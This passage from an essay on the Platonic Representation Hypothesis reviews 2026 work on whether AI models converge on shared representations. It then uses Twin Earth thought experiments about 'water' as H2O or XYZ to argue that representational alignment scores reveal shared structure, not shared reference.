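*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models converge to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), however, argues that larger models get higher similarity scores partly by chance, because their vectors contain more numbers and researchers can pick the best match from more layers. After correcting for both effects, it found little evidence that models converge on the same overall layout, though their nearest neighbors still matched. *What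 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that models increasingly agree on which items are neighbors but not on how far apart they are.

This is still in dispute. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that how the correction handles the choice of layers can remove the evidence for a common overall layout, and they conclude that the question remains open.

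The twins would score perfectly on all these measures, since their neighbors and distances are the same. If externalists are right, their vectors for "water" could still represent two different liquids. So even perfect alignment doesn't show that two models represent the same thing. Landau and Keren reach a similar conclusion from Fodor's problem about dogs and badly lit horses. They think alignment can show that two systems organize information in similar ways, but not what either system's states represent.

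This doesn't refute the Platonic hypothesis. Landau and Keren distinguish a strong version, that models recover the structure of reality, from a modest one, that they learn similar statistical models of whatever produces their data. The twins fit the modest version. They also fit the strong version if "structure" means only the pattern of relations among things, because rain, rivers and thirst are related in the same way on both planets. The twins are a problem only for someone who infers from the alignment that both models represent H2O.

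Alignment is better evidence of shared narrow content, at least if narrow content is a matter of conceptual role. Two models whose nearest neighbors for "water" are "rain", "river" and "drink" probably use the word in similar ways. But the alignment score depends on which inputs researchers pair. If they pair identical sentences, the models trained on corpora that differ only in having "H2O" and "XYZ" exchanged will disagree wherever a formula appears. If they pair "water is H2O" with "water is XYZ", the same models will match exactly. The weights don't determine which pairing is right. The second pairing suits a comparison of the two formulas' roles, but researchers comparing what the models represent about H2O will need a reason to choose either.

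A low score also doesn't show that two models represent different things. Two models with very different designs could be trained on Earth, one on cookbooks and the other on shipping records. "Water" might then have quite different neighbors in each, such as "flour" in one and "hull" in the other. An externalist can still say that the word refers to H2O in both models, as it does for a cook and a sailor.
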